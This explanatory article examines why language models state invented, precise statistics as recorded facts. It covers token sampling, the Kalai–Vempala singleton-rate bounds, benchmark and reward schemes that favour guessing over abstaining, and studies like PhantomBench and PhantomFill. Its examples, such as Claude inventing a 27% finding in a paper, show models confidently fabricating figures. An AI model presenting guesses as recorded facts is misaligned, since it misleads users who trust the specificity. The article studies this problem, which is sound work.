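# Why language models fabricate specific figures for sparsely documented questions

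## What counts as a fabricated figure and how a model comes to write one

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write more like it. Such models usually answer correctly when asked for a well-known statistic. When few or no documents record the statistic, many models still give a number, exact to the decimal place and worded as if it came from a table. A fabricated figure is a specific number that a model presents as a recorded fact when it has no record of it, even if the number happens to be close to the true value.

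Sam Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes one that he was unusually well placed to catch. In April 2026 he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a research paper. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the paper himself, with Kirsten Jack, and published it in 2018. The two of them ran poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. It was a qualitative study, it did not look at memory, and the number 27 per cent appears nowhere in it. (The summary also got the year wrong.)

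Illingworth writes that he could not have told from the summary that anything was wrong if the paper had been someone else's, and a figure like 27% makes a sentence seem checked. He does not mention whether he gave Claude the text of the paper or only its title. If Claude had the text, it misreported a document it had been given, but if it had only the title, it wrote from memory about a paper that may have barely appeared in its training data. He adds that the models have become much better since then in his own use. His anecdote gives a fair picture of what a fabricated figure looks like, but it does not show how common the problem is.

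### How a model writes a number

Models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in numbers, single digits and short runs of digits. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score $\ell_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

The program picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by probability, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *DEL* (2026), a paper on training models to handle numbers, describes the same procedure for numeric answers. To write a rate of 3.6%, for example, the model produces "3", then the decimal point, then "6".

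Suppose someone asks for the unemployment rate of Van Buren County, a small county in Tennessee, and the model has written "The unemployment rate in Van Buren County was". Suppose it now gives "3" a probability of 30%, "4" another 30%, "5" 20%, and spreads the rest over other tokens (these numbers are made up for illustration). These probabilities reflect little more than the usual range of American unemployment rates. The program still picks a token, because softmax probabilities add up to one and there is no blank option. Say it picks "4". A decimal point almost certainly follows, because that is how people print unemployment rates, and then another digit, with perhaps a one-in-ten chance for each. The user reads "4.3%" and can't see that the model gave that figure a probability of about 3%. The decimal place only follows the usual format, so it isn't a sign that the model had precise information.

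A model may well give a different figure when asked the same question again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying that no figure is known or published. A model generates an abstention token by token, just as it generates a figure, so it abstains only if training has made opening words such as "I know of no published figure" likely enough. Those words have to come early in the answer, because after "the rate was" most of what plausibly follows is a digit.

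Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text by adjusting its weights, the numerical settings of the network. Its parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from those weights without looking anything up. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model answers people. Developers often use these stages to reduce hallucinations, the field's broad term for plausible falsehoods.

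*Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) points out that the usual pretraining objective rewards only the exact token and treats all wrong numeric tokens alike. If the text has a 6, a predicted 7 is penalized as much as a predicted 1 of the same probability. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) gives the example of a prediction of 1.98 that misses the true value by 1.00 but can still incur a smaller penalty than a much closer number, because more of its tokens match. A model can still learn from its training text which values are likely, but the objective gives it no direct signal that 3.7 is close to 3.6.

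There are three views on why the probability ends up on digits when the model has no record to draw on. The first is that facts appearing only once in the training data make some errors unavoidable. The second is that scoring and answer formats reward a guess. The third is that the model fails to retrieve information it has stored and writes a habitual number instead. Kalai and colleagues argue for the first two together. All three could be true at once, so the open question is how much each one explains.

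### Four questions that get the same kind of answer

A reply of "3.9%" looks the same whatever lies behind it. Four quite different situations can.

Many documents report the national unemployment rate for September 2025, so a model whose training data reach that far should simply give the figure when asked.

Van Buren County's unemployment rate in November 2025 was 3.6%, according to *There are no labor force estimates for Oct. 2025*, a local news report that covered the area's counties one by one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes monthly rates for more than 7,500 areas below the national level, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and most of those figures probably appear only in a database and perhaps an article or two. They belong to the long tail, the many facts that each appear in few documents. A model should give the Van Buren County rate if it has retained it and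 abstain otherwise.

The same question about October 2025, one month earlier, has no figure as its answer, and the official tables show a dash for that month. A federal government shutdown suspended the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* confirms that nobody collected the October data afterwards. The survey is also the main input to the models that produce local rates, so the agency cancelled that month's state and metropolitan releases too, according to its *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*.

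The national rate, one of the most heavily reported statistics there is, has the same gap. A figure can therefore be unmeasured without being obscure, and a model can have learned a series thoroughly and still be asked a question about it that has no answer. Other gaps are permanent. Outside New England, the agency's local programme covers only cities with at least 25,000 inhabitants, so it has no monthly rate for smaller towns in any month.

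Finally, a question may be about something that doesn't exist, such as East Van Buren County, Tennessee. A careful reply would point out that there is no such county. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this situation in *PhantomBench*. They recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 invented terms and entities, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike", and discarded any that appeared in a corpus of over two trillion tokens. Then they asked language models about the rest. Six widely used open models treated the inventions as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant, which presupposes that they exist. The questions about dates are the closest parallel to requests for figures, and results on these varied widely between models. When asked when an invented entity arose or took place, Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain about 1% of the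 time and Gemma 3 12B 77% of the time.

Models may also respond to questions about rare real things much as they do to questions about invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented things had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare real things, and 0.322 with those on common things. They tested mostly fairly small open models, and abstention rates don't show whether the models distinguish rare things from invented ones internally.

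### Estimates and fabrications

A figure can be an estimate without being fabricated, as the official county rates show. The household survey is too small to yield monthly rates for counties, and some counties have no surveyed households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore builds the county rates from several sources, including payroll surveys and unemployment insurance records, and ties them to the national survey. Van Buren County's 3.6% is an estimate, but there is a record that the agency published it, and anyone can look up the method.

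An estimate becomes a fabrication when the reply presents it as a recorded figure. Nine of the other counties in the local news report had rates between 3.2% and 4.6%, with an average of about 3.9%. A model that had those nine rates but not Van Buren's could reply that it has no published rate for the county, that rates in the area ran from 3.2% to 4.6%, and that something near 3.9% is a reasonable guess. That would be an honest and quite useful estimate, provided the nine rates are real. "The unemployment rate in Van Buren County was 3.9%" would be a fabricated figure, even though the number is the same. Writing "approximately 3.9%" hardly helps, because it signals doubt only about the value and the reader still believes that a record exists. Similarly, a value for October 2025 estimated from those for September and November is fine as long as the reply says how it was obtained.

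This definition is narrower than some terms in the literature, and it excludes arithmetic errors such as a wrong multiplication. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, note that "numerical hallucination" has no agreed meaning, and they use it for errors ranging from miscounting to copying a number wrongly to inventing one.

Fabrication is also harder to test for, because it depends on what information the model had, and a test checks only the answer. If a model with no record of the county happens to write the correct rate, 3.6%, the test marks a fabricated figure as correct. If the model recalls a real rate from the wrong year, the test marks an error even though the figure wasn't fabricated. Counts of wrong answers are therefore an indirect measure of fabrication, though they are the best evidence available on most of these questions.

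### How tests count errors

The simplest measure is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer at the precision asked for. Some tests are slightly less strict. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, illustrates its grading with the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain of the value as not attempted.

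Exact match does not register how far off an answer is. Absolute relative error does, by dividing the size of the miss by the true value:

$$\frac{|\text{answer} - \text{true value}|}{|\text{true value}|}$$

For the coal coke question, an answer of 25 is off by 0.8% and an answer of 28.0 by 13%. An answer of 3.9% for Van Buren County would be off by 0.3 percentage points, or about 8%. That is a respectable estimate, but exact-match scoring would mark it wrong, just as it would an answer of 39%.

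"Hallucination rate" needs more care, because researchers use the phrase for two different fractions. Take 100 questions, of which a model gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and abstains on the other 16. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides the wrong answers by all the questions, which gives 24/100, or 24%. Jackson and colleagues divide them by the questions that the model did not get right, partial answers included, which gives 24/40, or 60%. So 24% of all the model's responses are wrong, and it guessed on 60% of the questions it did not get right. Both statements describe the same test. (Among the 84 questions it chose to answer, the share of wrong answers is a third number, 29%.)

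A hallucination rate can be a share of all questions or only of those the model failed to get right, and the difference matters when comparing models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave an acceptable account of 38.8% of the subjects they were asked about. Llama hallucinated on 30% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. As a share of the questions each failed to get right, the rates were 49% and 96%. Artificial Analysis (2026) used this second measure when it reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fallen to 51%, from 92% for its predecessor. The 51% therefore does not mean that half of the model's answers were wrong. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the drop must have come from the model guessing less when it did not know the answer.

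The second fraction suits a study of fabrication better because it measures what a model does when it lacks the answer. But a model that gets 90 questions right and 8 wrong and abstains on 2 has a rate of 80%, worse than the 60% of the model above, although it gives wrong answers a third as often. A model can also reach a very low rate by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

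There is no true value for October 2025 or for East Van Buren County, so exact match and relative error do not apply. Any number the model gives is wrong, so the two hallucination rates both equal the share of questions it answered with a number.

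## First view: facts that appear only once in training data make errors unavoidable

In pretraining, a model learns to write text that resembles its training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain assumptions this alone makes a model write falsehoods, even if every document it learned from is true. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People post many true sentences of this kind, so a model that imitates them will write new ones, and almost all of those will be false, because nobody can work out what one person had for lunch from what other people had.

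The training data contains many sentences that give a small county's unemployment rate for one month. These sentences are fairly predictable, and nearly all contain a number. When someone asks about a county and month that the data doesn't cover, a model that imitates those sentences writes a number too. How often this happens depends on how many facts the training data left out.

### Estimating what the training data left out

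Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often new sentences will state facts missing from a training set, using only the set itself. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it is now called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a training set has ten sentences that give county unemployment rates. Four give the same rate for Los Angeles County, four give the same rate for Cook County, and two small counties get one sentence each. Two of the ten sentences state a fact that appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next sentence from the same source states a missing fact is 20%.

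To see why, remove one of the ten sentences at random and check whether the other nine still contain its fact. They do if the sentence was about Los Angeles or Cook County, and they don't if it was about one of the small counties. The removed sentence is therefore new to the other nine 20% of the time, and a fresh sentence should be new about as often. Ten sentences give only a rough estimate. With a billion independent examples, the bound that Kalai and colleagues quote puts it within about 0.02 percentage points of the truth, with 99% probability. (Real documents copy one another, so they aren't independent.)

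The singleton rate is this same share applied to questions and answers. It is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. Because the rate is a share of examples rather than of distinct facts, it is 20% in the set above, even though half of the four facts appear only once.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others are missing from it altogether, and the unavoidable errors fall on those missing facts. A model can memorise the facts it saw once, so it doesn't have to get them wrong.

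In the simplest version of their result, Kalai and Vempala showed that with 99% probability

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for sandwiches, which offer an enormous number of possible falsehoods. It is large for statistics. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, from 0.0 to 100.0, so there are 1,000 false statements for each true one. The term then comes to 30 percentage points, and a singleton rate of 20% leaves no floor at all. The 2023 version also has no questions in it and no way for the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues dealt with all of this two years later, by a different route.

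### From writing answers to judging them

They first showed that a model which writes few errors must also be good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Imagine a test in which each item is a question with a proposed answer. Half the time the answer comes from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half the time it is a wrong answer picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of wrong answers, and otherwise rejects it. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in its own writing satisfies

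$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid answers and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If the numbers differ between questions, the formula uses the largest $|\mathcal{V}|$ and the smallest $|\mathcal{E}|$.

The factor of two follows from the two mistakes the model can make. If it accepts a wrong answer, it writes that answer with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, but the answer appears in the test with probability only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. If it rejects a right answer, it gave that answer too little probability. A calibrated model must then spread the missing probability over other answers below the threshold, nearly all of which are wrong.

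A model with no information about Van Buren County might give each of the 1,001 possible rates the same probability. Each probability is just below the threshold of 1/1,000, so the model rejects every rate. It therefore misjudges all the right answers, which make up half the items. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99.8%, counting both the true rate and an abstention as valid answers. The actual error rate is 1,000 in 1,001, or 99.9%.

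The term $\delta$ compares the share of the model's own output that clears the threshold with the share of the training text that does. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small $\delta$ after pretraining. If the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities of those answers up or down would lower the training loss, so training should already have made that adjustment. They also cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and the post-trained one was less so. But those tests used exam questions with four options, so they did not measure $\delta$ on facts that a model writes freely.

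### The floor for a percentage

The main theorem is about what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of equally likely possibilities and independently of every other answer. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". Nothing in the training data then bears on a question that they leave unanswered, so for the purposes of the proof one can pretend that someone draws its answer after training has finished. On such questions no model can judge proposed answers better than a coin would. Twice its rate of misjudgement is therefore at least about the share of questions that the training data left unanswered, and the singleton rate estimates that share. With at least 99% probability,

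$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is miscalibration, as before.

Suppose that all the questions ask for percentages with one decimal place, that the singleton rate is 20%, and that there are a billion training examples and no miscalibration. The second term is 2/1,000, or 0.2 percentage points. In the third, the logarithm of a billion is 20.7 and its square root is about 31,623, which gives 159/31,623, or 0.5 points. The floor is then

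$$0.200 - 0.002 - 0.005 - 0 = 0.193$$

So the model answers at least 19.3% of the questions wrongly. The second half of the theorem shows that this lower bound can't be much higher, because some calibrated model answers at most about 20.0% of them wrongly.

The 20% is hypothetical, as in Kalai and colleagues' birthday example, and the result depends heavily on the sample size. With a million training examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to 8%, and with ten thousand there is no guaranteed minimum. This drop comes from the proof's allowance for chance and doesn't mean that smaller training sets lead to fewer errors. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for a narrow class of facts, such as the unemployment rates of small counties, than for all of a model's factual questions together.

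The floor on the error rate is also an average, weighted by how often each question comes up in the training text. If small counties come up more often in users' questions than in the training text, the error rate will probably be higher.

More training data wouldn't necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. They expect facts that appear only once in places like the minutes of public meetings. The rate for a small county in a given month seems like a plausible example too.

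### Varying the share of facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 version by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They took 20,000 film records from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. To make each training set, they repeated some records more than others and drew 5,000 examples from the result, varying how uneven the repetition was to raise or lower the share of facts seen only once. They trained a bigram model on each set. This simple language model chooses each entry based only on the one before it. Each model generated 5,000 records, and the researchers counted those that were not among the 20,000 true ones.

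The share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%. Under the bound, a calibrated model would produce nearly 100% false records when every fact was seen once, so these models must have been badly miscalibrated. Consistent with this, Miao and Kearns measured higher miscalibration in the sets with more once-seen facts.

They then deliberately raised miscalibration, without changing the training set, by counting some examples twice when training the model. Double-counting 312 of the 5,000 examples halved the rate of false records in some cases. The effect disappeared when they double-counted nearly all of them, because the examples' relative weights then stayed almost the same.

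The direction of these results supports the theory, but a bigram model is a poor test of it. The model chooses the year based only on the genre, so it can give the wrong year for a film that appears a hundred times in its training data. Kalai and colleagues treat these errors as a separate problem, caused by a model too simple for its task, and the film experiment mixes them with errors caused by facts that appear only once.

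Miao and Kearns also trained four transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 10,000 invented biographies. All four were small by today's standards. When 27.65% of the facts appeared only once, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training, and the smallest model, T5-Small, then wrote about 40% fewer false statements. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while repetition at the start of training cut them by 8% to 10%. These mixed results are consistent with a lower bound, because miscalibration reduces the minimum rate of false statements but a model can still exceed that minimum.

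Those rates are for text the models wrote freely. The researchers also gave the models the beginning of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthday is", and checked how they completed it. This is much closer to asking for a statistic. In T5-Small, the late repetition made little lasting difference to the share of wrong completions, which would have kept falling slowly without it.

### Statistics are partly predictable

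The theorem fits birthdays well, because you can't infer one person's birthday from anyone else's. But Kalai and Vempala concede that a model might hallucinate less about "predictable eaters", people with regular eating habits. Most official statistics, including unemployment rates, are also predictable to some degree.

Suppose a model has learned that rates around Van Buren County ran from 3.2% to 4.6%, and that the county's own rate is equally likely to be any of the 15 values in that range. A guess is then right one time in 15 instead of one time in 1,001. If the same were true of every unanswered question in the worked example, the error rate would fall only from about 20% to 18.7%. Knowing the range reduces the size of the errors far more than their frequency. A guess within the range can't miss by more than 1.4 percentage points, whereas a guess between 0 and 100 could miss by 50.

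The theorem counts both misses as errors, and Kalai and colleagues say plainly that their framework ignores the size of an error. What it estimates is how often a model will lack the figure it is asked for. That is actually close to what a study of fabrication needs, because a lucky guess presented as a recorded figure is fabricated too. It is less use to someone who wants to know how far to trust the number. (Some statistics follow exactly from others, as an unemployment rate follows from the number of unemployed people and the size of the labour force. If a model has both of those and can divide, the theorem gives it no reason to get the rate wrong.)

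Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, analyzed the case where some unseen statements are more plausible than others. If each plausible candidate has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, the model will write, on average, between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$ right candidates for every wrong one. For the 15 county rates, that is one right answer for every 14 wrong ones.

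They tested the idea on materials science and genomics. In the materials experiment, they trained two open models on sets in which between 0% and 100% of the examples came from a combination of chemical elements that appeared only once, then asked for the formulas of materials that the models had not seen in training. The more once-seen combinations in the training set, the more formulas the models got exactly right. One of the models, tested on unseen materials from the same source as its training data, also produced more wrong formulas. The number of right formulas still rose when the researchers kept the number of different combinations fixed, so the variety of the training data doesn't explain the effect. A larger share of once-seen examples seems to make a model give more new answers, both right and wrong. Whether that carries over to official statistics is a guess.

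The theory also leaves some fabrications unexplained. Kalai and Vempala point out that most academic papers are listed in several places, such as CVs, institutional pages and indexes. The share that appears only once in training data should therefore be low, and the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models have invented them anyway, which Kalai and Vempala suggest may be due to limited model capacity. The theory also doesn't explain why a model gets a statistic wrong when many documents report it. The theorem assumes that every question has a right answer, so it doesn't cover the unemployment rate for October 2025.

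### Models that abstain

The floor on errors disappears if the model abstains. If the training text in the worked example always answers its questions, a model that answers the questions it has seen and says "I don't know" to the rest makes no errors. All of its output is above the probability threshold, but only about 80% of the training text is, so $\delta$ is about 20 percentage points, which cancels the singleton rate. By the theorem's measure, this honest model is badly miscalibrated because it abstains far more often than the text it learned from.

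Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. They give the counterexample of a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for any question those can't answer.

Only some kinds of miscalibration help, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that in the 2023 framework, which has no abstentions, even a miscalibrated model will almost certainly hallucinate if it ever writes a statement that is absent from its training data. Falsehoods far outnumber facts, and the model can't tell them apart, so a new statement is nearly always false. This may be why repeating examples helped in some of the experiments by Miao and Kearns, who suggest that repetition steers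 a model towards facts it has learned with high confidence. They warn that such a model might also bring up those facts where they don't belong.

The first view therefore explains well why a pretrained model writes "4.3%" as the unemployment rate of a county absent from its training data. The model imitates text by people who knew the rate, and people who don't know a county's rate seldom write a sentence to say so. The view doesn't explain why the habit survives post-training, when developers could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame that on how the field scores its tests.

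## Second view: scoring and answer formats reward a guess

Rarity explains why a model has no figure for a small county, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it gives one anyway because tests reward guessing. Most tests of language models give a guess some chance of earning a point and an abstention none. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students, who bluff in exams but later learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences. They argue that models don't learn this because they are always in exam conditions.

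### What a guess is worth

Most tests measure accuracy, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 5% chance of writing the exact figure, a guess earns 0.05 points on average, while an abstention earns 0. A guess scores better on average than an abstention whenever it has any chance of being right.

That changes once errors cost something. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess is worth

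$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times (-1) = -0.90$$

More generally, if a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average. This beats an abstention only if

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1 point the threshold $t$ is 50%, with 3 points it is 75%, and with 9 points it is 90%. (The 2025 version of the paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Even very small penalties make the wildest guesses lose points on average. A guess with a 5% chance of being right does so when the penalty is more than 1/19 of a point.

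A test that penalizes wrong answers can still reward fabrication if it accepts approximate figures. Suppose a model has learned only that Van Buren County's rate is one of 15 equally likely values between 3.2% and 4.6%. If the test requires an exact match, a guess of 3.9% is right one time in 15 and loses 0.87 points on average under a one-point penalty. If the test accepts anything within 0.3 percentage points, the same guess is right 7 times in 15 and loses only 0.07 points on average. With a slightly wider tolerance, the guess would gain points on average, even though the model has no more information about the rate.

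In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues use results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to show how little guessing can add to accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model. Per hundred questions, it gave 51 more answers, with 2 more right and 49 more wrong. That is a success rate of about 4% for the extra answers, though these are two different models, so the extra answers weren't all guesses.

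With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Both would do worse than a model that abstained on every question and scored 0. Any penalty above about 0.04 points would rank gpt-5-thinking-mini above o4-mini.

A question like the one about the unemployment rate in October 2025 is also of little use in an accuracy test, because no reply can earn a point and so it can't separate good models from bad ones. A model tuned to do well on such tests therefore sees mostly questions that have an answer, and this may well teach it to treat every question as if it had one.

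### From scoreboards to training

Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten widely used benchmarks treat abstentions. Nine mark each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and SWE-bench, in which a model must repair faulty software so that it passes tests. The exception is WildBench, which has another language model grade each reply from 1 to 10. Judging by its grading guide, an "I don't know" may still get a lower mark than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

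Most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics or programming, and hardly any of their questions resemble a request for a county's unemployment rate. The argument holds only if a habit of guessing carries over from those questions to questions about obscure facts.

This view also requires an explanation of how leaderboards affect a model's weights. Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. In their account, developers want a high rank and so build models that guess.

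Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common form of post-training, can encourage guessing more directly. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kinds of answer that earned points more likely. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Honesty over Accuracy* that the usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns a point one time in twenty, and each lucky guess makes the model slightly more likely to guess again. When they trained a small model on logic puzzles with no penalty for errors, it almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. A one-point penalty for errors during training cut wrong answers to below 2%.

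That is good evidence that the reward can produce the habit. But the evidence comes from puzzles that a model can solve by reasoning, and reasoning alone can't determine a county's unemployment rate.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, which are test questions that include the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. They suggest instructing the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Some human exams work this way, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

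Earlier tests had also penalized errors, but most did not tell the model. Kalai and colleagues object that a hidden penalty forces a trade-off on developers, because a model that guesses less often scores better if the penalty is high but worse if it is low. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust to it and could in principle score best at every penalty level.

Open rubrics would also change which methods look worthwhile to a developer. Suppose a developer has a model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. This withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones, so accuracy falls. But under an open rubric with a one-point penalty, the score rises if more of the withheld answers are wrong than right. A developer using the open rubric might well adopt a method they would have rejected on accuracy alone.

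Asking a model the same question twice and withholding the answer if the two replies differ should catch many fabricated figures. A model that picks at random among 15 plausible county rates will repeat its first pick only one time in 15, so the method would withhold its answer the other 14 times. The method can't catch a wrong number that the model gives every time.

Kalai and colleagues tested stated thresholds in the version of their paper that Nature published in 2026. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models under different instructions about abstaining. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below a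 model that always abstains.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that models responded even less to penalties. They gave 11 frontier models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, and told them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

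Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, saw the same flat response to penalties between 0.1 and 100 points. They also asked the models how confident they were, then calculated what would have happened if the threshold rule had decided for them, using those stated confidences. On the hardest of their three tests, with penalties of 10 points or more, all ten models would have lost less. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09. The models had expressed some useful doubt and hadn't acted on it. (They were also overconfident: even with the rule applied, none of the ten would have matched a model that always abstains.)

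These tests consist mainly of problems to solve and multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Requests for statistics are more like SimpleQA questions, which may partly explain why the models in the Nature experiment abstained more often.

Moon tested 12 saved versions of smaller open models, drawn from four model families, on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased abstention or left it unchanged.

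To test whether these models simply couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them their own answer with the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold.

Small models, at least, don't seem to consider scoring when they answer. If scoring makes them guess, it must do so through habits learned in training. Mohamadi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about frontier models. This fits the incentive view, but it also means that adding a penalty to the prompt is unlikely to stop a model from inventing a statistic.

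### Forms with no room for "unknown"

Software that uses a language model often needs the model to fill in a form instead of writing prose, usually in JSON, a format that pairs named fields with values. *PhantomFill* (Usman, July 2026) tested what models do when the form has no place for the honest answer.

Usman asked 13 models how people were reacting to each of 40 invented social-media posts. Each post came with counts of likes and replies (12,400 and 870 for one post) but not the text of any reply, so any description of the mood was a fabrication. Only the answer format changed. Models replied in prose, in a form where every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank, or in a form whose fields required a real value, such as a sentiment chosen from a fixed list.

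| Model | Fabricated in prose | Fabricated in a form with an escape value | Fabricated in a form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B (open) | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 fabricated an answer in 1 of 40 prose responses, but in all 40 when it had to fill in a form. The rarity of the facts can't explain this difference, because the replies were missing from the prompt itself, and GPT-5.5 nearly always said so when it could write a sentence. When the form let it mark a reply as missing, it did so every time.

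Usman also explicitly told the models not to infer sentiment. In an earlier version of the task, that instruction had cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%, but with the required form, GPT-5.5 still fabricated every time.

The open models are weaker evidence that the form increases fabrication. All nine fabricated in every required form, but most had already fabricated in nearly every prose answer, which left little room for an increase. In a further test, Usman used software that sets the probability of any token the form doesn't allow to zero, so that the model could not refuse in prose. Five open models fabricated in 98% to 100% of these trials. When Usman allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value, they never chose it for the sentiment in about 200 trials, though they chose it 12 times for a less important field about how controversial the post was. The lack of an escape value therefore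 can't be the main cause of fabrication in these models.

The Claude models differed widely. Haiku refused the required form all 40 times and explained in prose why it couldn't fill it in honestly. Opus refused 39 times out of 53. Sonnet mostly filled it in, and fabricated about as often as it had when answering in prose. Haiku is the smallest of the three and Opus the largest, so size doesn't explain the pattern. Usman attributes it to training, which is plausible, although the study had no information about how Anthropic trained the models.

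If a model refuses in prose, a program that expects a form will usually treat the refusal as an error. Opus avoided this in a second set of trials, about customer phone calls that nobody had transcribed. It returned a valid form of its own design, with one field to report insufficient data and another for the reason.

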